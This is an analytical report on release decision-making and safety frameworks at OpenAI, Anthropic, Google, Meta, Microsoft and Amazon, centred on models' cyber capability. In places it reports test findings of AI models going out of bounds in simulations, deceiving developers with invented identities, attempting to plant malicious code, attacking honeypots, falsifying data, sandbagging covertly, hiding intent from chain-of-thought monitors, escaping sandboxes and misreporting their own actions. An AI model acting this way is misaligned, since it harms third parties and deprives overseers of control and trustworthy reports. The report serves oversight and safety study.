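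The result also doesn't show how well Astra would resist an attacker who keeps changing a request to find a version that works. Astra did worst on cyber among the test's five categories. By comparison, it refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biological threats and violence.

The better evidence about the complete system comes from people and programs that tried to break it. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that would unlock a broad range of prohibited help without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. These tests show that the safeguards were hard to defeat in the time available, but they cannot rule out remaining jailbreaks.

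OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack something without being asked, using the decoy test it built after the Hugging Face incident. Astra never targeted the decoys, or honeypots, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about 56% of attempts. Astra solved the real task in 1.3% of attempts, so it nearly always failed the task and still didn't target the decoys.

That is a clear improvement on the behaviour that caused the July incident. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match this test, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. But the test covered only two planted services. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of such limits. It writes that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

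### The UK AI Security Institute's results

In one AISI test, Astra did not stay within bounds. The testers simulated a difficult cyber evaluation in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They wanted to see whether the model would attack outside software projects to finish its task. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not reach any real system.

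When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 attempts (12%). In some of these, it invented identities to deceive developers and tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it went out of bounds in 2 of 500 attempts.

Clear instructions prevented nearly all of this behaviour, but many users will not think to prohibit an attack on an unrelated company. Although Astra often asked for permission before acting, it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply.

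It is unclear how far these results apply outside a simulation. Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, often included statements that the environment might be fake. If the model attacks only when it has correctly identified its environment as simulated, the results are less worrying. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. AISI also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real incidents.

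The same doubt applies to the favourable results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

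OpenAI almost certainly had AISI's findings before the release. They appear in the system card dated 3 September, and the card's log of later changes does not list AISI's results as an addition. It is less clear whether the people who approved the release had considered them. OpenAI had already announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient. In the card, OpenAI links the approval to its internal Safeguards Report but does not specify whether that report included AISI's findings.

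AISI had also run out of time to finish testing how well monitors would catch Astra during long tasks with tools, so the decision-makers cannot have had those results. AISI did not publish its report that Astra had solved the Zero Energy range until December.

### Why OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring

The unfinished tests concerned a risk that OpenAI had identified. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. In one test, OpenAI told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

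Monitors that can also see a model's actions are harder to fool. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypots, a monitor with full access to its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI writes that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance by the model.

This weakness mattered little for the cyber rating, since Astra was already at the top level. It mattered more for the decision to release, because a model that can hide its intentions could also look safer in tests than it is. OpenAI disclosed the problem on launch day and said it was confident in releasing Astra because the model had been more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions.

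The argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are reliable, because a model that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring. But OpenAI was using good behaviour in tests to make up for weaker monitoring when Apollo doubted that such tests could show much and AISI had found a situation in which the model behaved badly. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment. It did not say what the limit was, so future decision-makers can set it when they next want to release a model.

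### Did OpenAI follow its instruction to halt development?

Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt work on a Critical model until it had a standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, and by 18 August some training and testing was running under its new security requirements. Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, which is weaker than requiring a halt.

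OpenAI may still have followed the rule. It did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, and it says it restarted the large training run on 28 August only after new safety and security requirements were in place. If those requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard, OpenAI had written the standard before the duty to halt took effect, so the rule would not have required it to halt.

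This defence depends on when a model counts as Critical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. In August, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, but it continued some development for more than three weeks before giving the model that rating. If it had applied the same approach as in February, the halt would have begun on 7 August and lasted until the new standard was ready.

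OpenAI does not appear to have publicly amended the instruction, and it still applied the existing framework in its September statements. On 1 September, it wrote that Astra's rating required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but did not mention a halt or a separate Critical standard.

The public record therefore does not establish a breach. It shows that OpenAI used selective pauses instead of a general stop and has not explained how these satisfied the rule. A dated copy of the Critical standard, with the name of the person who approved it, would help considerably in determining whether there was a breach, as would a record of when the SAG first concluded that Astra was Critical.

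### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, whose article is quoted in the newsletter thezvi. She said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It was also worse at staying within its authorised scope, as it continued with tasks without permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

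OpenAI had accepted weaker monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra because the model seemed more honest and more respectful of limits than GPT-5.6 Sol. Releasing a successor that was worse on both counts would have been hard to defend on the same grounds, although OpenAI did not publicly give this as its reason.

OpenAI decided not to release the model, though it could have released it to a few users or added more safeguards. Restricting the cyber functions would not have solved the problem, because a model that misreports its own actions is a risk even to a well-meaning customer. OpenAI kept the underlying base model and hoped to train later GPT-6 models from it.

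Jain gave the reasons for the decision, and Altman defended it on CNBC. According to thezvi, Altman treated it as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. Neither Jain nor Altman is on record as having made the decision. OpenAI has not disclosed the SAG's advice or the model's cyber rating, and its public explanation includes no test scores showing how much worse the model was.

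Researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, so the case is good evidence that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that anyone can stop a launch the chief executive wants, because Altman publicly supported the decision to stop this one and there is no sign that he ever opposed it.

The cancellation was also separate from another training pause that month. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. The company said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of those models. OpenAI's later training guidelines, dated 29 September, list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as the officers who should approve such training. OpenAI has not published a similar list of names or posts for release decisions.

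## Who decides at Anthropic, and why was Mythos Preview held back?

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together approve the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and any release plans that follow from them. The board of directors and an independent trust usually hear about these decisions afterwards. Anthropic chose to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The policy almost certainly did not require this, because it has no threshold for cyber capability.

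Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. As under OpenAI's framework, an attack on one hospital would fall far below that level, but an attack that cut off electricity and payments across several countries might reach it.

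### From a Risk Report to a decision

The main document under the policy is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes how dangerous its models are, what it does to reduce the danger, and whether it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's own specialists carry out the assessments and write a draft. Other staff then review the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

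The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that depend on it. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The two officers therefore cannot pass on a favourable conclusion without their colleagues' objections.

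The RSO is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The RSO approves relevant development and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy, receives reports of possible breaches, and decides how to interpret unclear wording. This gives the RSO more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. If Anthropic needs both officers' approval for a release, the RSO can block it.

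The strength of that veto depends on how disagreements between the two officers are resolved, and on who appoints the RSO and who can remove them. Version 3.4 specifies none of this. If the chief executive could replace the RSO at will, the RSO would find it hard to hold out against him for long.

Other employees provide a further check. Anthropic must give the full Risk Report to at least 200 of them and a version with minimal redactions to all staff with regular clearance. Until July, all of those staff were entitled to the full text. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and it needed to restrict some very sensitive information. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets a quarterly summary of these reports. At least one board member must be able to receive reports about the RSO.

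Anthropic's chief executive also cannot rewrite the policy alone, whereas OpenAI's can. He and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. This should prevent the two officers from relaxing a rule the week before a launch, but the policy has still changed often, with five versions taking effect between February and July 2026.

### When the board and the trust must approve

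The board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report in one situation, when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose Anthropic's staff find that a new model could seriously help attackers, but that a rival's public model helps them almost as much. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because of the rival's model, the chief executive and the RSO cannot approve the report unless the board and the trust both agree.

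The rule is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to cite its competitors as justification. But version 3.4 does not define a "major role", and the RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy. The RSO, one of the two officers whose authority the exception limits, can therefore decide whether it applies. The board and the trust could object when they received the report, but the officers would already have approved it.

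The approval also covers the Risk Report, not each launch. Anthropic can make the same argument in public statements, which neither the board nor the trust has to approve. It did so in June 2026, when it responded to a US government order over Fable 5 by pointing out that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. This did not breach the rule, because Anthropic was defending a model it had already released.

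### Who the trustees are and what they control

The LTBT's five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic has also announced the appointments of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Cuéllar joined.

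The trust's main power comes from Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, provides for these directors to hold a majority of the board seats. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

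In early October the trust did not have a working majority. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, of which the trust controlled four, but one of those four was empty. The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The others were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi. Amodei, as chief executive, breaks ties, so if the six had divided evenly over a report that needed the board's approval, he could have approved it, and only the trust's separate vote could have stopped him.

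The new structure may not give the trust full control of a majority either. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust will elect three directors outright, but its choice for the seventh and deciding seat needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. HeadTopics rewrites other outlets' stories, so this needs checking against the filing.

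Anthropic also set up the trust so that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust agreement is not public, so the exact conditions are hard to check. Under the S-1, the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trustees, and says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

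That criticism matters less for the trust's power to choose directors, because trustees can pick competent ones without understanding exploits. They do need expert help to judge a Risk Report. Since version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, they have been able to request an outside review of a report and approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes, and they have been entitled to regular briefings.

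### A policy without a cyber threshold

Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems that have enough access and independence to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The fourth covers models that automate research so well that progress in AI, or in another sensitive field, speeds up dramatically.

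None of the rows in the table covers a model's ability to help a person break into computer systems. Even if Anthropic's staff found that a model was better at hacking than any before it, the table would not require them to take any specific action. OpenAI, by contrast, has specific duties when it finds that a model's cyber capability is High or Critical.

The four thresholds are a minimum, so Anthropic may analyse cyberattacks in a Risk Report if it considers them a catastrophic risk. Hacking can also come under the third threshold when a model does it without being asked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that in September 2026 the company raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cyber evaluations. The policy therefore deals more directly with a model that attacks a company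 on its own than with a criminal who uses the model to attack one.

The timing of Risk Reports creates a second gap. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months rather than with each new model. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5, which reached its first users on 9 June. A company can assess a model carefully before launch and write the full report later, but then approval of the report cannot have authorised the launch.

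Version 3.4 partly fills this gap. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model, which can be a system card. The policy does not expressly require this shorter analysis to go through the steps that apply to a Risk Report, such as internal criticism and notice to the board and the trust.

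Several looser rules therefore apply when a release decision depends on cyber risk. The RSO must approve "relevant" releases based on Anthropic's risk assessments. If an earlier Risk Report described certain safeguards, Anthropic must keep to them or report the change. Anthropic also tests models under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it addresses legal requirements such as California's in documents outside the RSP. Beyond that, the decision is a matter of judgement, most likely for the same two officers. The RSP does not clearly require them to consult the board or the trust first.

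### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software, but did not offer it to the public. It explained why most clearly two months later, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The company described Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use" and warned that without safeguards its abilities in areas like cybersecurity could cause serious damage. By this account, Anthropic added safeguards between April and June that were strong enough for a public release.

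Independent tests support the concern. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Mythos Preview completed the attack on a weakly defended company network in 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that someone with the unrestricted model might have carried out a long attack on a poorly protected business. It does not show that the model could have broken into a well-run bank, but poorly protected businesses are much more common.

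The policy then in force was version 3.1, which applied from 2 to 28 April. Anthropic's log of later changes does not list the removal of a cyber threshold, so version 3.1 almost certainly had none. Its commitments to delay applied only to models that had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic did not say it had reached until November. The thresholds for biological weapons and sabotage might have led to stronger safeguards or more analysis, but they would not have led to a programme for cyber defenders.

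Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could be more cautious than the policy required, for example by pausing development whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic said that this had always been true and that it changed the text because readers had found version 3.0 unclear. Anthropic used this freedom when it limited Mythos Preview to selected users.

Anthropic has not identified who made the decision. Version 3.1 predates the rule entitling the trustees to regular briefings, although Anthropic may have briefed them anyway. Amodei has since treated the decision as evidence of the company's character. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that when the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's record, Amodei replied with a list of costly choices that included delaying Mythos.

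Amodei conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each item on the list. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices were expensive and doesn't think they were schemes, but he believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. With Mythos Preview, safety and self-interest partly aligned, since an attack carried out with the model would have hurt Anthropic too. The stronger evidence for a safety motive is that the company released a model of the same class to everyone once it had safeguards it trusted.

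### One model, two levels of safeguards

Starting in June, Anthropic released each new model of this class in two versions. Fable was for everyone, and Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, was for vetted users.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | RSP version |
|---|---|---|
| April | Gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations only | 3.1 |
| 9 June | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders | 3.3 |
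| 12 June | Suspended both models for all users after a US government directive | 3.3 |
| 1 July | Restored Fable 5 | 3.3 |
| 1 September | Released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 November | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 3.4 |

When a user asked Fable 5 about a blocked subject, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had set the safeguards cautiously to release the model "both safely and quickly". It chose to launch earlier instead of waiting for more accurate filters, and accepted that some legitimate users would get a weaker answer.

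The US government had worked with Anthropic on supplying Mythos 5 to defenders. The Commerce Department's order three days after the launch covered only foreign nationals, so suspending American customers as well was Anthropic's own decision.

As far as is known, no company body had asked for the withdrawal, and version 3.4 of the policy still has no procedure for withdrawing a model in an emergency. Anthropic can clearly act within hours, but the policy does not specify which employee may order a withdrawal if the chief executive is unavailable or disagrees.

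In September Anthropic relaxed one restriction. Fable 5 had blocked requests to find vulnerabilities, but Fable 5.1 lets any user look for them in source code, the human-readable form of a program. The public still cannot use it to create exploits. Anthropic said Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, so it kept a wide safety margin in the filters. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

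There is a good case for the change, since programmers need to find flaws in their own code and Anthropic had already allowed such searches in another public model, Opus 5. But Anthropic made a form of that ability a standard feature within three months of a government order over Fable 5's ability to find flaws. The RSP's table of thresholds did not cover the change. Anthropic explained it in the system card but did not record who had approved it, at least in the card's summary.

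Vetted people and organisations could use Mythos 5.1 directly. Anthropic also built the model's capabilities into Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and sold it to any business with an Enterprise subscription, without the vetting required for direct access. These customers got the model's results through a defensive tool, which gave them less freedom to misuse the model than an open conversation would.

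The November release continued in the same direction, with Fable 5.2 blocking about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in blocks can't confirm this, because either more accurate or more permissive filters could have caused it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many harmful requests now get through.

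More organisations could also apply for Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme that Anthropic had recently expanded, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Over seven months, Anthropic had widened access to this class of model while the models got better at finding software flaws. In a test on 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in Mozilla's scans.

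Better behaviour may justify some of that. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also produced statements that it might be in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The sandbox results cover attacks that the model starts by itself, not misuse by a vetted user who turns out to be dishonest.

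### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Its first policy described these levels and the safeguards each one required. The promise did not depend on what competitors were doing.

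Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with a list of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever happens elsewhere and a second list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it will work towards the second list but cannot commit to following it alone.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards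 are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers the race that people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would have no duty to pause in that race, though it says it would strongly consider it. Even when the duties do apply, they are hard to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is and how careful its rivals are. It admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

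Calvin objects that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also considers the Frontier Compliance Framework weaker than the RSP and says it contains no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. The August Risk Report does include a section on how Anthropic reviews models before internal deployment. That section is useful, but it describes current practice, which Anthropic can change more easily than a binding rule.

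Anthropic replies that its old promise could have made the world less safe, because the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest. This is a collective-action problem, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but loses out if it slows down alone. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

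The argument is much stronger against a long halt in development than against holding back one model for a few months. During the weeks when the public could not use Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept working on its successor, supplied selected organisations and learned how defenders used the model. It lost revenue but kept its place at the frontier. A binding rule for cyber releases, such as a promise not to offer a model to the public until its safeguards had passed a set test, would therefore be far less of a burden on Anthropic than the promise it dropped. The example of Mythos Preview also does not refute Calvin's point, because he was complaining about commitments, and Anthropic had made none that covered this case.

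In November Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to see or expect AI capabilities improving twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November in which Anthropic based its finding on its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. In a section heading in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of gaslighting its readers about the risk from automated research.

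The finding brings both duties to delay closer to applying, but it may not trigger either. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wrote at the end of November that the leading American companies are often a few months apart. A company with a lead that small would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. For the second duty to apply, it would also need strong evidence that all its competitors were safe.

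In the same post, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic was delaying its next model anyway. It moved the start of pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the extra time would let the company protect its model weights better and improve alignment. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

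The delay is a counterexample to that reading, and six weeks is a long time when rivals are only months behind. It also went further than the decision on Mythos Preview, because it held up development and not just a release. But Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary, and version 3.4 would probably have allowed the company to start training in November if Amodei and the RSO had wanted to.

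## Who decides at Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI?

Meta requires its chief AI officer to approve the release of a frontier model. Microsoft leaves the decision to certain executives or their delegates, Amazon to its "senior leadership", and Google to an "appropriate governance function" that it does not identify. None of these four companies' safety frameworks gives the board a right to approve or veto a release, whereas a board committee at OpenAI can stop one.

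The four documents are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*. OpenAI has a separate document with the same title as Microsoft's. In the table, "not stated" means that the framework does not specify the point, though the company may have an internal rule on it.

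| Company and version | Cyber threshold | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | Role of the board | What staff must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated, though internal and outside experts may help | An "appropriate governance function" | Not stated | An assessment of residual risk, with a fuller safety argument if the model reaches the threshold |
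| Meta, version 2, 7 April 2026 | High: release could contribute substantially to a cyberattack or fraud that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | The director of alignment and risk | The chief AI officer, though one passage also lets the director approve | Oversees product and regulatory compliance | A public report with test results, safeguards and the reasons for release |
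| Microsoft, February 2026 | High: the model gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks | Not stated | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | General oversight | Test methods, results and doubts, a recommendation, and a public summary |
| Amazon, undated | The model enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | The evaluation team | "Senior leadership" | Not stated | A report to senior staff if a model exceeds the threshold, and public information about the tests |

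The same model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's. A model that helped a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws would cross Amazon's threshold. It would cross Google's only if Google also expected severe harm. One of Meta's scenarios concerns flaws in popular software that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find.

### Google's unnamed decision-maker

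Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published the first version of the framework in May 2024. Before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company, its staff normally test the model against critical capability levels, Google's name for its main capability thresholds, one of which covers cyber. Google measures the harm a model adds against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the cyber level even if a rival's public model is just as capable. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not define "severe" by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

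Staff also set an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. When a model reaches that threshold, they assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they conclude that the model is still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test has become too easy to be informative, but version 3.1 does not specify who must agree to the change.

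When a Google model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, which is an argument, open to checking by others, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. They may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often people have misused similar models, and what other companies already offer. Google has no equivalent to Anthropic's requirement that its board and an independent trust approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on competitors' models.

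The governance function must then find the residual risk acceptable before Google may release the model. This gives Google's reviewers a stronger say than OpenAI's safety committee, whose consent is not required before a launch.

The reviewers' identities are much less clear. Version 3.1 names no council, executive or board, and does not explain how the governance function relates to Google's executives or to the board of Alphabet, its parent company. The function could be a committee, one senior manager, or different people for different models. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the previous version, it said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance". Version 3.1's new governance section is one short paragraph that describes responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and mentions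 legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for passing problems upwards.

The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Without a public list of posts, outsiders cannot check whether the right people approved a release. Google could reply that committees change their names and that an auditor with access to its files could find out who sat on them. Published descriptions can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's dispute over whether it had disbanded its Preparedness team shows, but a list of posts would be easy to update.

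Google's required review for cyber misuse also covers only external releases. Google argues that background checks and access restrictions deal with employees who might misuse a model. Those measures would do little about a model that attacks something on its own, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Google separately and periodically assesses models for that danger once they reach a threshold for understanding their surroundings and evading basic oversight. A model could be very capable at hacking without reaching that threshold, and Google's staff could then use it without either review.

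Google is also fairly relaxed about theft of such a model. It acknowledges that well-resourced state attackers might want the weights, but recommends security aimed mainly at insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. It reasons that defenders could use AI to adapt after a theft and that stronger protection would sacrifice too much innovation. Google adds that its actual security may be stronger than it recommends.

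### Gemini 4 Argon's restricted release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Under Google's rules, the company may skip the usual capability assessment for a small, private release to trusted testers if its governance function finds the residual risk acceptable. It may do so even for a model that has reached the critical level, but staff must then supply a safety case.

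The exception has a good reason: outside security experts may find problems that Google's own tests miss. But the reviewers may have less evidence when they approve the early release than they would for a general one. They would need to rely on tests of an earlier version, for example, or assume the model is dangerous and restrict access accordingly.

Restricted access to Argon does not prove that Google used this exception, or that cyber risk was the reason. Companies also limit early access when they lack computing capacity or want to fix an unfinished product. The release would be useful evidence of who decides at Google if the company published the governance function's decision, its date and the tests the reviewers had seen.

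### Meta's two officers

Meta's director of alignment and risk is responsible for risk assessments, safeguards and the published reports. The director works under the chief AI officer, who oversees the whole process. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) identifies Alexandr Wang as the chief AI officer at the time of that July release.

The two officers first assign the model a risk level, using tests run without safeguards. Later they decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release, but the framework describes this step in two ways. Under one passage, the chief AI officer "or" the director can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Taken literally, this would let the director approve a model alone. Another passage makes release subject to the chief AI officer's approval. The two passages are compatible if the director can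 require more tests or safeguards but only the chief AI officer can approve release.

Weiss describes Meta as accelerating its AI push under Wang, so Wang has a strong reason to want the launches that need his approval. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have the same conflict of interest. At Anthropic a second officer must also approve, but Meta's second officer reports to Wang.

Wang and the director also confirm changes to the framework, which makes it a weaker limit on both of them. Meta was still developing its procedure for employees to report breaches when it published version 2. Under the plan, every report would go to an internal governance team and to both officers, so the chief AI officer would receive any report that accused him of breaking the rules. Employees could report anonymously, and Meta promised to protect them from retaliation. Anthropic goes further by requiring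 that at least one board member can receive reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer.

### How Meta rates a model's cyber risk

Meta describes its cyber tests in more detail than Google does. Staff begin with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine, and give the model ten attempts at each. If the model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is below 75% in every category of challenge, they rate the model "moderate or lower" for the two scenarios about hacking.

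This test is sensitive. If the attempts are independent and equally difficult, a model that succeeds 13% of the time has about a 75% chance of at least one success in ten. After a success, Meta provisionally treats the model as High and does not release it in the planned form until staff have run harder tests. Results that would confirm the High rating include a complete attack on a realistic company network that triggers no alarms, and a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. Meta assesses large-scale fraud separately.

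A model rated High may be released only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. Critical, the rating above High, is for models that could contribute to a catastrophe while still in development, or whose release would make one possible in a way that no safeguard can prevent. The first version of the framework listed "Stop" as the response to a Critical model and "Do not release" as the response to a High one. Version 2 replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

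The same update lowered the threshold for rating a model High. Under the old standard, a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so almost any alternative tool would keep it from being rated High. Now it needs only to contribute substantially to one. The new version subjects more models to special measures but gives the two officers more discretion to proceed. Whether it is stricter in practice depends on how much proof the officers require that the safeguards work.

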